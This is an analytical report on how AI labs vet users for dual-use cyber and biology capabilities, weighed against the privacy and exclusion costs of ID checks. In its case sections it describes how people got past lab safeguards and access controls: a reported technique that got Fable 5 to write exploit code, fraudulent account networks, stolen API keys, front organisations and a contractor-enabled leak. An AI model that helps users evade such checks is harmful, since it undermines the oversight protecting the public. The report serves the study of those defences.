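| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on power grids or bank transfer systems |
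| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access provides a government ID, a description of their security work and possibly a live selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. The target of reviewing applications within two days leaves little time to investigate an unusual applicant, so approval for this tier probably depends mainly on proof of identity and a plausible explanation of the work.

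In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes going through the programme after Claude's programming tool blocked a request. Anthropic approved Helton for "Dual-use cybersecurity activities" a few days later.

Red Team Access requires evidence that is much harder to invent. A security-testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof needs all of the following:

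- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with professional certificates
- a client reference, contract or test report from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed

The one-year rule stops a criminal from applying with a newly registered shell company, although they might buy an older one. Earning credit for discovering a new software flaw takes skill that a novice would not have. But this evidence is limited, because a capable attacker may have the same skills and certificates as a capable defender.

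Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually won't be enough. Independent checking avoids the weakness of Britain's company register, whose entries nobody verified.

### Employees, customers and governments

An approved organisation can include people the lab has not checked itself. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access covers every user in the organisation. For Red Team Access, the applying firm must confirm that it runs background checks and uses devices it controls, and it may add only members of the team named in its application. These rules make the firm responsible for checking its employees.

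A client of an approved firm could also avoid the vetting by going through the firm. Anthropic therefore requires firms to apply separately before using their access to serve clients. In a "managed service", the firm's own staff use Claude and the client receives only a finished product, such as a report. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients instruct the model directly. The draft American rule for cloud companies addressed a similar problem by requiring resellers to check their customers.

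The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might use the capabilities for another purpose. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

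After approval, Anthropic normally stores users' data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Anthropic is also developing a system that would let companies keep the data on cloud servers they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. This could catch an employee who misuses the model, but it is a weaker protection against misuse by the company's managers, because they would control both the records and the review.

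### Following one request

Suppose a company's file server runs an old program with a publicly known flaw. A user asks Claude to check whether an attacker could use the flaw to get in.

The first user is anonymous and has provided only an email address and a rented phone number. Claude can explain the flaw and help install an update, but its classifiers may block a test of whether the flaw can be exploited. The user could be the company's technician or someone planning to steal the company's files.

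The second user makes the same request after showing Anthropic a passport. The classifiers may block this request too, because an identity check alone does not enrol anyone in the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic now knows whom to ban if the user keeps trying, but it has learned nothing about the server.

The third user is a security professional with Defense Access. That tier covers confirming flaws, so Claude should help with their request. If they then ask Claude to write a new exploit and break into the server, they need Red Team Access.

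| Request | Anonymous user | ID-verified user | Defense Access | Red Team Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install an update that fixes the flaw | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Check whether the flaw can be used | May be blocked | May be blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write an exploit and break in | Blocked or sent to a weaker model | Blocked or sent to a weaker model | Outside the tier | Allowed with authorisation |
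| Encrypt the files and demand a ransom | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic intends these results, but the classifiers sometimes allow requests they should block and block requests they should allow. Anthropic warns approved users that the classifiers may still block permitted work.

An OpenAI user with a verified ID would likewise need Daybreak approval to get fewer refusals. Daybreak Blue would let an individual make the request to GPT-6 Sol under relaxed rules, but the standard rules would still apply on GPT-6.2 Astra.

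Even after the most thorough vetting, a lab may not know who owns the server a user wants to test. Some applicants for Anthropic's Red Team Access have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But an employee of an approved applicant could later enter the address of a competitor's server. Unless the request looks suspicious, Anthropic might discover this only if it examines its records or the competitor complains.

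### Biology depends more on institutions

OpenAI's biology programme vets organisations rather than independent researchers. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their connection to the organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. The planned research must also fit the organisation's mission, so a property company that wanted to study vaccines would have more to explain than a hospital would.

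Approved uses include developing medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests. In the contract, the organisation confirms that it has ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, and it generally agrees to cover claims against OpenAI that result from a breach of the terms.

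This is close to the plan by Feldman and colleagues in which institutions vouch for their scientists, and in both cases an institution may be reluctant to report its own staff. A 24-hour deadline helps only if someone there notices the problem and is willing to report it.

OpenAI has separate arrangements for GPT-Rosalind, which it offers for more advanced life sciences research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes less restricted services for selected institutions that already have contracts with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access.

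Anthropic opened its strongest model to biologists more slowly. In August 2026, it still blocked professional biology and drug-development questions on Fable and limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models. By September, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Participants could use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to professional research. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the expanded programme.

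Anthropic grants permission for one field at a time, so a security professional with Red Team Access still faces the normal biology safeguards. This limits the damage if Anthropic misjudges an applicant or someone steals an approved account.

### Google and outside testers

The Google DeepMind proposal by Shah and colleagues is about vetting customers who want a dual-use capability. Google also supported research on outside experts who need unusual access to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

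*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) compares six types of access with seven security risks. The paper, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Some outside testers only send questions to a model and read the answers. Others may examine its internal workings or training data, which could let them steal the model or alter it. The framework matches security measures to the type of access, with stricter controls for deeper access.

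Two of the framework's principles also apply to ordinary customers, whom it does not cover. A lab should give people only the access their task requires and end it when the task is over. Hurel and colleagues list access that lasts too long as a separate risk. An approved security firm creates this risk if it forgets to remove an employee who has left. OpenAI and Anthropic let firms limit access to particular staff, but the firms have to keep the list of those employees up to date.

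### Age checks for adult features

An age check can unlock a feature without any review of the user's work or purpose. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age, but the company later postponed the launch. In January 2026, OpenAI began using people's ChatGPT activity to estimate whether they were under 18. Adults it wrongly treated as minors could restore full access by taking a selfie.

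An age check suits a restriction meant only to exclude children. But a verified adult could ask for a sexual story about an invented character or about a colleague, so an age check does not replace safeguards against outputs that abuse real people.

### The order to exclude foreign nationals

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, it received a US government order to block every foreign national from both models. Anthropic's existing checks could not reliably establish users' nationality.

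The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a French student in Boston, who has an American address, and wrongly blocked an American tourist in Paris.

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that day because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models remained available.

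Most of what a lab records about its users does not establish whether they are US citizens. A phone number or payment card may show which country issued it, but foreigners living there can get both. Even an ID check may not be enough, because Anthropic accepts driving licences, which American states issue to many foreign residents, and someone who shows a foreign passport may also be a US citizen. Vetting a user's employer helps little, since an American company can employ people from anywhere.

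The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this narrow technique did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

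Critics also questioned the government's choice of remedy. Kahn reported that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called it "cartoonish" to keep the best models from Britain while favouring exports of advanced chips to China. Nationality is a poor guide to how someone will use a model. The order excluded a British hospital's security team but, as written, would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable.

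Some of Anthropic's vetted customers were the first to regain access. On 26 June, the government approved a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable. Approving a list of named organisations was presumably easier than approving millions of people whom Anthropic had never vetted.

The government lifted the order on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, even for "deemed" exports, in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

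Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. To comply with a similar order without suspending access for everyone, a lab would have to ask a very large number of people for passports or other proof of citizenship, in case a government one day needed the information.

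Anthropic resolved the June dispute by improving an output safeguard. It trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. On 1 July it began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide, regardless of nationality.

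## How well do the labs' checks hold up?

People have got past the labs' checks with invented identities, stolen accounts and inside help. Most of the public evidence comes from the labs, which can report only the misuse they notice. No lab appears to have reported that a customer who passed its strictest vetting used the access for an attack, but most of these vetting programmes are less than a year old.

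### False identities

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), there were more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with requests from unrelated customers.

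The 24,000 accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so losing one made little difference, and the networks replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. At the average American price of a verification code, passing 24,000 phone checks would cost about $6,000. If every account had needed a separate identity at $50, the illustrative price used earlier, the total would have been $1.2 million. A company that trains advanced AI models could pay that, but it might struggle to find so many usable identities.

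These accounts faced Anthropic's lighter checks, because the company began asking some users for ID only in April. In February it had already responded by tightening verification for education, security research and startup accounts, the types that fraudsters had exploited most often.

The copying continued. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators of 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. Some of the increase must come from later traffic, and Anthropic may also have found accounts it had missed.

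Anthropic was asking some users for ID by then, but it has not said how many of Alibaba's accounts it asked, so the accounts may have passed the check or never been asked. Having to pay did not stop them either, because the networks used virtual cards, and similar networks used stolen cards.

Outsiders cannot verify these counts, and Anthropic has an interest in them because it cites the copying as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their own models.

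### Stolen accounts

A stolen account lets an abuser benefit from a check that somebody else passed. In December 2024, Microsoft sued members of a group it calls Storm-2139, which had used Microsoft customers' credentials to make abusive images. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group also resold the access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities.

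Microsoft says the output consisted of thousands of images of celebrities, women and people of colour, many of them sexually explicit, violent or hateful. *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, places the developers in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Traceability failed here because the account records pointed to the customers whose credentials the group had stolen. Microsoft cancelled the first stolen credential, but more soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Microsoft learned more from its lawsuit than from the account records. The Record reports that a court order let Microsoft seize a website connected to the group, after which some members began blaming one another.

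The group had to get past Microsoft's filters as well as its access controls, so better filters could have blocked the images even though the accounts looked legitimate.

Hackers use stolen accounts in the same way. Many target API keys, the secret codes that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account. Anthropic found that one group of data thieves used a victim's key for about three weeks while attacking other organisations. A French-speaking activist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month-long campaign against political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

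Asking the rightful owner for a passport would not have prevented either campaign. Software sends the key automatically, so a lab cannot demand a selfie with every request. The lab can still restrict a key to approved internet addresses, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, and investigate when an account's activity suddenly changes.

### Real people used as cover

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned the accounts of a Russian influence operation. The operation ran an unusually elaborate front, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operation recruited local people who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. A fabricated person seems to have managed them.

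The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. OpenAI rated the operation's impact as Category Five on a six-category scale, its highest rating yet for an operation it had disrupted.

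But the operators got into ChatGPT by disguising their location, not by using the front. They connected from Russia, where OpenAI offers no service. Neither OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* nor the press coverage suggests that the centre applied for vetted access or that its staff lent their accounts.

The centre had much of what a reviewer vetting it might look for, including real employees and original research. Its staff could have shown genuine passports and truthfully described their work. An identity check would have confirmed these details but not revealed who was in charge.

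A front can also list real people who have never worked for it. In August, OpenAI exposed another Russian operation, this one built around the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a group of experts based in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found at least three of its own current and former experts on the institute's list of affiliates. None of them had heard of the institute. A lab could have discovered this by contacting the experts, but not by reading the institute's website.

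Resellers create a similar problem, since one person can open an account that many others use. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer used it to draft a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Checking the reseller's passport would not have identified that customer.

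### Insiders and approved users

The best-known leak of a restricted model involved someone with legitimate access. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group from a private online chat reached it on launch day through a contractor's systems.

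One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The group had reportedly used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems.

Anthropic needed tighter limits on what the contractor's systems could reach, and an alert when someone outside the approved group used the model. A stricter ID check would only have confirmed the name of the contractor's employee, who presumably had a real name on file and permission to do some work for Anthropic.

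A genuine company can also misuse AI. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites to a French advertising agency that used Claude to write and rewrite political stories in about 20 languages, apparently for paying clients. Anthropic does not say whether the agency had passed any check, but a search of the business register would have shown that it was a real firm.

Professional credentials do not prove good intentions either. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws through the official reward programmes of two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Public credit for discovering a flaw, which Anthropic accepts as evidence for Red Team Access, has the same weakness.

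### Which failures need monitoring

A stricter ID check would help most against false identities. The other failures involve genuine documents or accounts that have already passed the check, so the lab has to monitor how people use their accounts.

| Failure | What a stricter ID check would do | What monitoring could notice |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | Make each account harder to open and replace | Similar requests from many accounts |
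| Real identity, lent or obtained by deception | Little, because the documents are genuine | Work that does not fit the applicant, or many people using one account |
| Stolen account | Little, unless the lab repeats the check | Sudden changes in location, volume or type of request |
| Verified person who turns to misuse | Help to trace and ban the person | Harmful requests, or use beyond the approved work |

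Monitoring also helps when users give false identities. Anthropic identified the copying campaigns partly from shared payment methods, synchronised activity and narrow, repetitive prompts. Even a harmless-looking request, such as one to act as an expert data analyst, becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

But monitoring requires records, and some customers arrange for the lab not to keep them. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request connected to research on making a virus more transmissible. The request came from a platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries covert access to American models. The platform used a service that retained no data, which hid what its users were asking. The filter still worked because it checked the request as it arrived, but Anthropic had less evidence with which to find related activity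 later.

Filters also have limits. In two other cases, scientists used Claude to study toxins that might be made into medicines or weapons, and the filters let most of the work through. Anthropic concluded that it could offer its most advanced biology capabilities safely only through programmes that check users and institutions. This conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, which already runs such a programme, but the two toxin cases support it.

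### Where restricted access has held

Some attempts to reach restricted models have failed. In 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It said it wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group tried more than a dozen approaches but never reached the model, though it did steal API keys from other companies.

Anthropic also reported no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, and no malicious hacking on any Mythos or Fable model between December 2025 and August 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence that vetting works. The models were available for only part of that period, Anthropic could count only what it detected, and anyone could use Fable without being vetted.

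Fable's record is more informative about output safeguards. The Chinese lab Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after the safeguards made the results less useful. Its employees then switched to copying from an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model, because they judged those models less well protected.

### Do banned users come back?

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. The sixteenfold increase could reflect more abuse, better detection, more users or stricter enforcement of location rules. The number of people banned is unclear because the totals are for accounts, and one reseller network can hold 20,000 of them.

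Many banned users return. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to other accounts. The covert biology platform returned within days of its ban, and within weeks its developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes banning accounts linked to a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier.

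These cases show that ordinary bans often fail, but they do not show that bans backed by ID checks fail too. Anthropic does not say whether the biology platform's new identities had passed a document check or were only new names and email addresses. Nor has it published how many accounts failed its ID check or how many of their owners returned. The labs can count only the returning users they recognise, so any published return rate would probably be too low.

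Microsoft has some evidence that disrupting the supply of fraudulent accounts can help. In December 2023 it used a court order to close websites that sold them. Microsoft saw sign-ups for its services immediately fall by about 60%, close to the share it had been identifying as abusive. The sellers then tried to rebuild, and Microsoft went back to court the following July. The 60% fall doesn't measure how much fraud the action prevented over the longer term.

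### The missing comparison

No lab appears to have published misuse rates for verified and unverified users, or for paying and non-paying ones. Ban totals and case studies cannot substitute for these rates. A thousand bans of verified users would be alarming if the lab had verified 10,000 people, but much less so if it had verified 50 million.

Publishing the misuse rates of verified and unverified users would help, but it would not show what verification achieves, because people who choose to verify differ from those who don't. Suppose a service has a million users and 10,000 of them misuse it. Half of all users verify, but only 1,000 of the abusers do. The misuse rate is then 0.2% among verified users and 1.8% among the rest, a ninefold difference, even if verification has not changed anyone's behaviour.

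The bias can also make the checks look less effective than they are. If a lab asks for ID mainly when an account looks suspicious, its verified users may have a higher misuse rate than its other users. Approved security professionals also make more requests that resemble attacks, and more of those requests succeed because their filters are relaxed.

A lab could avoid these problems by choosing at random which users to ask for ID. For example, it could take 200,000 people who want to edit photographs of real people, ask half of them for ID, and let the other half continue as before. It would apply the same filters to both groups, and reviewers would judge suspected misuse without knowing who had verified their identity.

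Suppose 200 people in the unchecked half misuse the feature. In the other half, 30,000 people leave and 70,000 verify, of whom 80 misuse it. The check has reduced misuse on this tool by 60%, from 200 people to 80. Comparing the misuse rate among verified people (0.11%) with the rate in the unchecked half (0.20%) would give a reduction of about 43%, which is too low because it omits the abusers who left when the lab asked for ID.

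The experiment would need to prevent people from changing groups. An abuser asked for ID might open new accounts until one is assigned to the group without checks, which would make the check look more effective than it is. The lab could introduce the check in some countries before others, although some users would disguise their location. The experiment would also need a large sample, because serious misuse is rare. If one user in 10,000 misuses a feature and the check halves that rate, two groups of 100,000 users would produce about ten cases without the check and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

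Even a well-run trial would miss abuse by people who switched to another company's tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that abusers increasingly use several companies' models, so labs would have to share data to measure how often this happens.

No responsible lab would help unvetted strangers with dangerous pathogens to run an experiment. For its riskiest capabilities, a lab could instead vet every user and randomly assign some of those it approves to extra checks, such as repeated identity checks or closer review of their requests. This would show whether the extra checks catch borrowed and stolen accounts that the first check missed, though it would not measure the effect of vetting itself.

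## What do these checks cost legitimate users?

Most people who show an AI company their passport have done nothing wrong. Suppose a service has a million users and 10,000 of them misuse it. If it checks everyone, it collects documents from 99 honest people for every abuser. If it checks only 10,000 suspicious accounts, half of which belong to abusers, that ratio falls to one to one, but it misses the other 5,000 abusers. Honest users who are checked risk having their documents exposed in a data breach, and some lose access because they cannot pass the check.

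### Stolen identity documents

In October 2025, the chat platform Discord announced that someone had broken into its customer support records to extort a ransom. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimates that the breach may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The records could also include names, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff.

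Discord had these photographs because users had appealed against decisions about their age. Appeals create a particular risk because the document has to be kept until a person has looked at it. Anthropic also uses ID checks to let some users with flagged accounts appeal.

Discord blamed its contractor 5CA, which replied that its systems were secure, according to Cyber Daily. Users who sent Discord a driving licence had no say in which contractor would handle it.

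A much larger breach hit IDScan, an American company that checks IDs for bars, car rental firms and cannabis shops. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, reported that the stolen data on sale also included 10 million identity cards and more than three million travel documents. According to Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, IDScan told Illinois authorities that hackers had access from 1 April to 2 September 2026 and that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people. If that estimate and the figure of 153 million scans are both right, the hackers had ten to twelve licence scans per person on average. That is possible, since people visit bars more than once, but IDScan has not explained its estimate.

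Breaches like these can also make other companies' identity checks easier to pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both require a physical document and may ask for a live selfie, so a stolen scan should not be enough. But a forger can use the real name, number and photograph on the scan to make a fake document. As forgeries become cheaper, it also becomes cheaper to replace a banned account.

### What the labs and Persona keep

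OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona to check IDs. In February 2026, security researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on the open internet. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the files described 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that linked a person to terrorism or espionage.

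The files contained code, not customers' documents. In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, explained that an engineer had left a readable version of the company's website code on a test site. Users' browsers already download the same code in compressed form. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the problem, but the site had been up for 12 days. Harris acknowledged that the company had no clear policy against exposing such files.

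The larger concern was what Persona might do with an ID besides comparing it with a selfie. Rick Song, its chief executive, told Gioino that the 269 checks were options and that no customer needed them all. Song also denied that Persona had any relationship with the US immigration agency ICE or the data company Palantir.

Persona then hired Trail of Bits, a security firm, to examine its source code for three engineering weeks. According to *An independent code review of Persona’s data practices* (Song, 2026), the firm found no evidence that Persona sent facial data to police or financial databases. This is better evidence than the company's word, but Song acknowledged that Trail of Bits had no access to customers' data and that a company determined to hide something could do so in ways the code would not reveal.

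The review also confirmed that Persona's software stores biometric data, such as face scans, for at most three years. Within that limit, the company that ordered the check decides how long to keep the data.

| Check | What the company receives | How long Persona keeps the data |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT age check | Age information, such as a date of birth, but not the ID | Deletes the ID after verification |
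| Anthropic's ID check | Access to the records when needed, for example for an appeal | Anthropic decides, but its help page gives no period |
| Discord's 2026 trial | The user's age | Up to seven days, according to a help page Discord later deleted |

The OpenAI statement that PC Gamer quotes about the age check does not cover the company's separate check on developers. In *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer pointed out that Persona lets its business customers retrieve information from a user's ID. The post doesn't show that OpenAI has done so.

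Anthropic does not copy the images that Persona holds for it, and has promised not to train its models on them. This means there are fewer copies to steal, but a company that stores documents for many businesses is an attractive target.

Deleting all identity data immediately would reduce the damage from a breach but make bans harder to enforce. Enforcing OpenAI's limit of one verified account or organisation per person requires somebody to keep enough information, though not necessarily the photograph, to recognise the same person later.

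### People who cannot pass

The World Bank estimated from data up to 2021 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Its 2025 Global Findex, an international survey of how people use financial services, reported that about 1.3 billion adults had no account at a bank or mobile money provider. Even more people have no payment card, because many accounts do not come with one. AI companies' checks turn away far fewer people than these figures suggest, since many of the people counted are children or have no internet access. But the rest cannot pass a check that requires an ID or card they do not have, even if they are honest about who they are and what they want to do.

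OpenAI accepts only IDs from supported countries, so a valid ID is not always enough. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user answering a question about Russian IDs noted that Persona's database had a category for Russian internal passports, although OpenAI did not support Russia. The only advice the user could find was to try it and see. A Russian who has moved to Germany, which is supported, may still have only Russian IDs.

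Other people pass the document check and are still refused access. A developer signing as Mike L wrote in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that Persona had confirmed their documents on 8 August 2025, but OpenAI refused access without giving a reason or allowing another attempt.

Developers described several other problems in *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*. One said Persona had rejected their genuine ID because they had aged over 12 years. Another had a broken phone camera, missed the deadline and could not get a new link. A third had already verified a personal account and had to wait 90 days to use the same ID for a business.

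OpenAI staff explained in the thread that verification could fail if an account had triggered an "integrity flag", even when the ID was valid and the customer spent heavily. They offered to investigate individual cases and said one developer's organisation had since been approved. These complaints illustrate how checks can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens because people who verify quickly rarely post about it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the share of honest applicants it rejects.

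Even a low error rate can affect many people. A check that wrongly rejects 1% of honest users would turn away 9,900 of the 990,000 in the opening example, almost as many as there are abusers.

Developers who fail OpenAI's check can keep using whatever they already had. The staff member in the thread said OpenAI could make rare exceptions by hand, but under its current rules nobody can override a result, and the company will not give details of a decision. An explanation could teach an abuser what to change, but that is a weak reason for secrecy when the only problem is a blurred photograph or an ID that the applicant has already used. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for people who still cannot verify.

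### Questions people won't ask under their own name

People have good reasons to ask a chatbot some questions anonymously. They may be planning to leave a violent partner, looking for an abortion where it is illegal, or wondering whether their employer is committing fraud. Users may reveal more to a chatbot than to a search engine because they tend to explain their whole situation.

People appear to avoid sensitive topics when they feel watched. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell immediately after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US government surveillance online. The longer trend turned downwards too. Reading an encyclopedia article about al-Qaeda is legal, and most readers were presumably students, journalists and curious people.

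Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017) found a similar effect in Google search data from the United States and 40 of its trading partners. People rated how likely each search term was to get someone into trouble with the US government and how personally sensitive it was. Searches fell for terms rated likely to cause trouble and, outside the United States, for personally sensitive terms as well.

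Both studies measured reactions to news of government surveillance, which may have frightened people more than a company's request for ID would. But people could forget that news, whereas users face an ID check directly. Someone worried about the police also has reason to care about a company's records. Anthropic, for example, promises not to share verification data for marketing but may disclose it when the law requires.

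People cannot always predict when they will face an identity check, and someone who fears that a question will lead to an ID request may decide not to ask it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that Persona may ask for a selfie, an ID or both, depending on the country, and software is used to identify which adults look young enough to need the check. Anthropic's triggers are broader. The labs can reply that they leave most conversations alone. OpenAI and Anthropic do not ask every user for a passport, and an account with a phone number and a payment card was never fully anonymous. Companies could still deter fewer questions by limiting ID checks to a specific risky feature, so that users know a question about abortion will not trigger one.

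### Defenders who have to wait

Vetting also affects who can protect themselves from hackers. The organisations that Anthropic selected for access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software. A volunteer who maintains a small but important piece of software did not have the same access and would have needed help from one of the selected organisations.

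The strongest argument for giving large suppliers access first is that their customers benefit too. When Microsoft uses a model to find a flaw in Windows and releases an update, a clinic in Nairobi gets the fix without applying for access to the model. But Microsoft will not check the appointment system that a local programmer wrote for the clinic.

Early access for large suppliers can even increase the pressure on everyone else. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out which flaw an update fixed, then attack organisations that have not installed the update. As large companies find more flaws, small organisations have more updates to install promptly.

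The labs have tried to include smaller defenders. With the April release, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February. Both labs also have tiers for individuals.

Credits cover the cost of using a model, but users still need approval. Independent testers cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, and a small firm may need two testers with professional certificates to qualify. A well-known certificate can cost more than $1,000, which is a modest expense for a consultancy in London but may be several months' pay for a researcher in a poorer country. A volunteer maintainer who gets access still needs time to check the model's findings and write the fixes.

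Labs could accept other evidence that is hard to fake. A maintainer could prove they control a software project by adding a code from the lab to the project's public files. The lab could then allow stronger tests of that project alone. Someone who stole the maintainer's account could misuse this access, but the damage would be smaller than if the permission covered every target.

### Proving one fact without showing an ID

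A company often needs only one fact from an ID, such as whether the user is over 18. In *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, McConvey (2026) says the IDScan breach strengthens the case for digital credentials that reveal only that fact. These credentials can use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it.

Suppose Ana wants to use an image editor that is open only to adults.

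1. An issuer, such as a passport office or bank, checks Ana's identity. It sends her phone a credential that contains her date of birth and a digital signature, which nobody else can forge.
2. The image editor asks for proof that she is over 18.
3. Ana's phone calculates a proof that it holds a credential with a valid signature and a date of birth at least 18 years ago. The proof reveals neither the date nor her name.
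4. The image editor checks the proof with the issuer's public key, a number that anyone can use to test the issuer's signatures. It does not have to contact the issuer, so the issuer need not learn which site Ana visited.

This proves Ana's age but does not stop her from opening ten accounts. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, describes a credential that can prevent that. The issuer gives each person only one, and websites cannot use it to track that person across sites.

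One way to do this is to put a secret number, s, in the credential. Ana's phone combines it with the website's name to calculate a pseudonym:

pseudonym = H(s, website)

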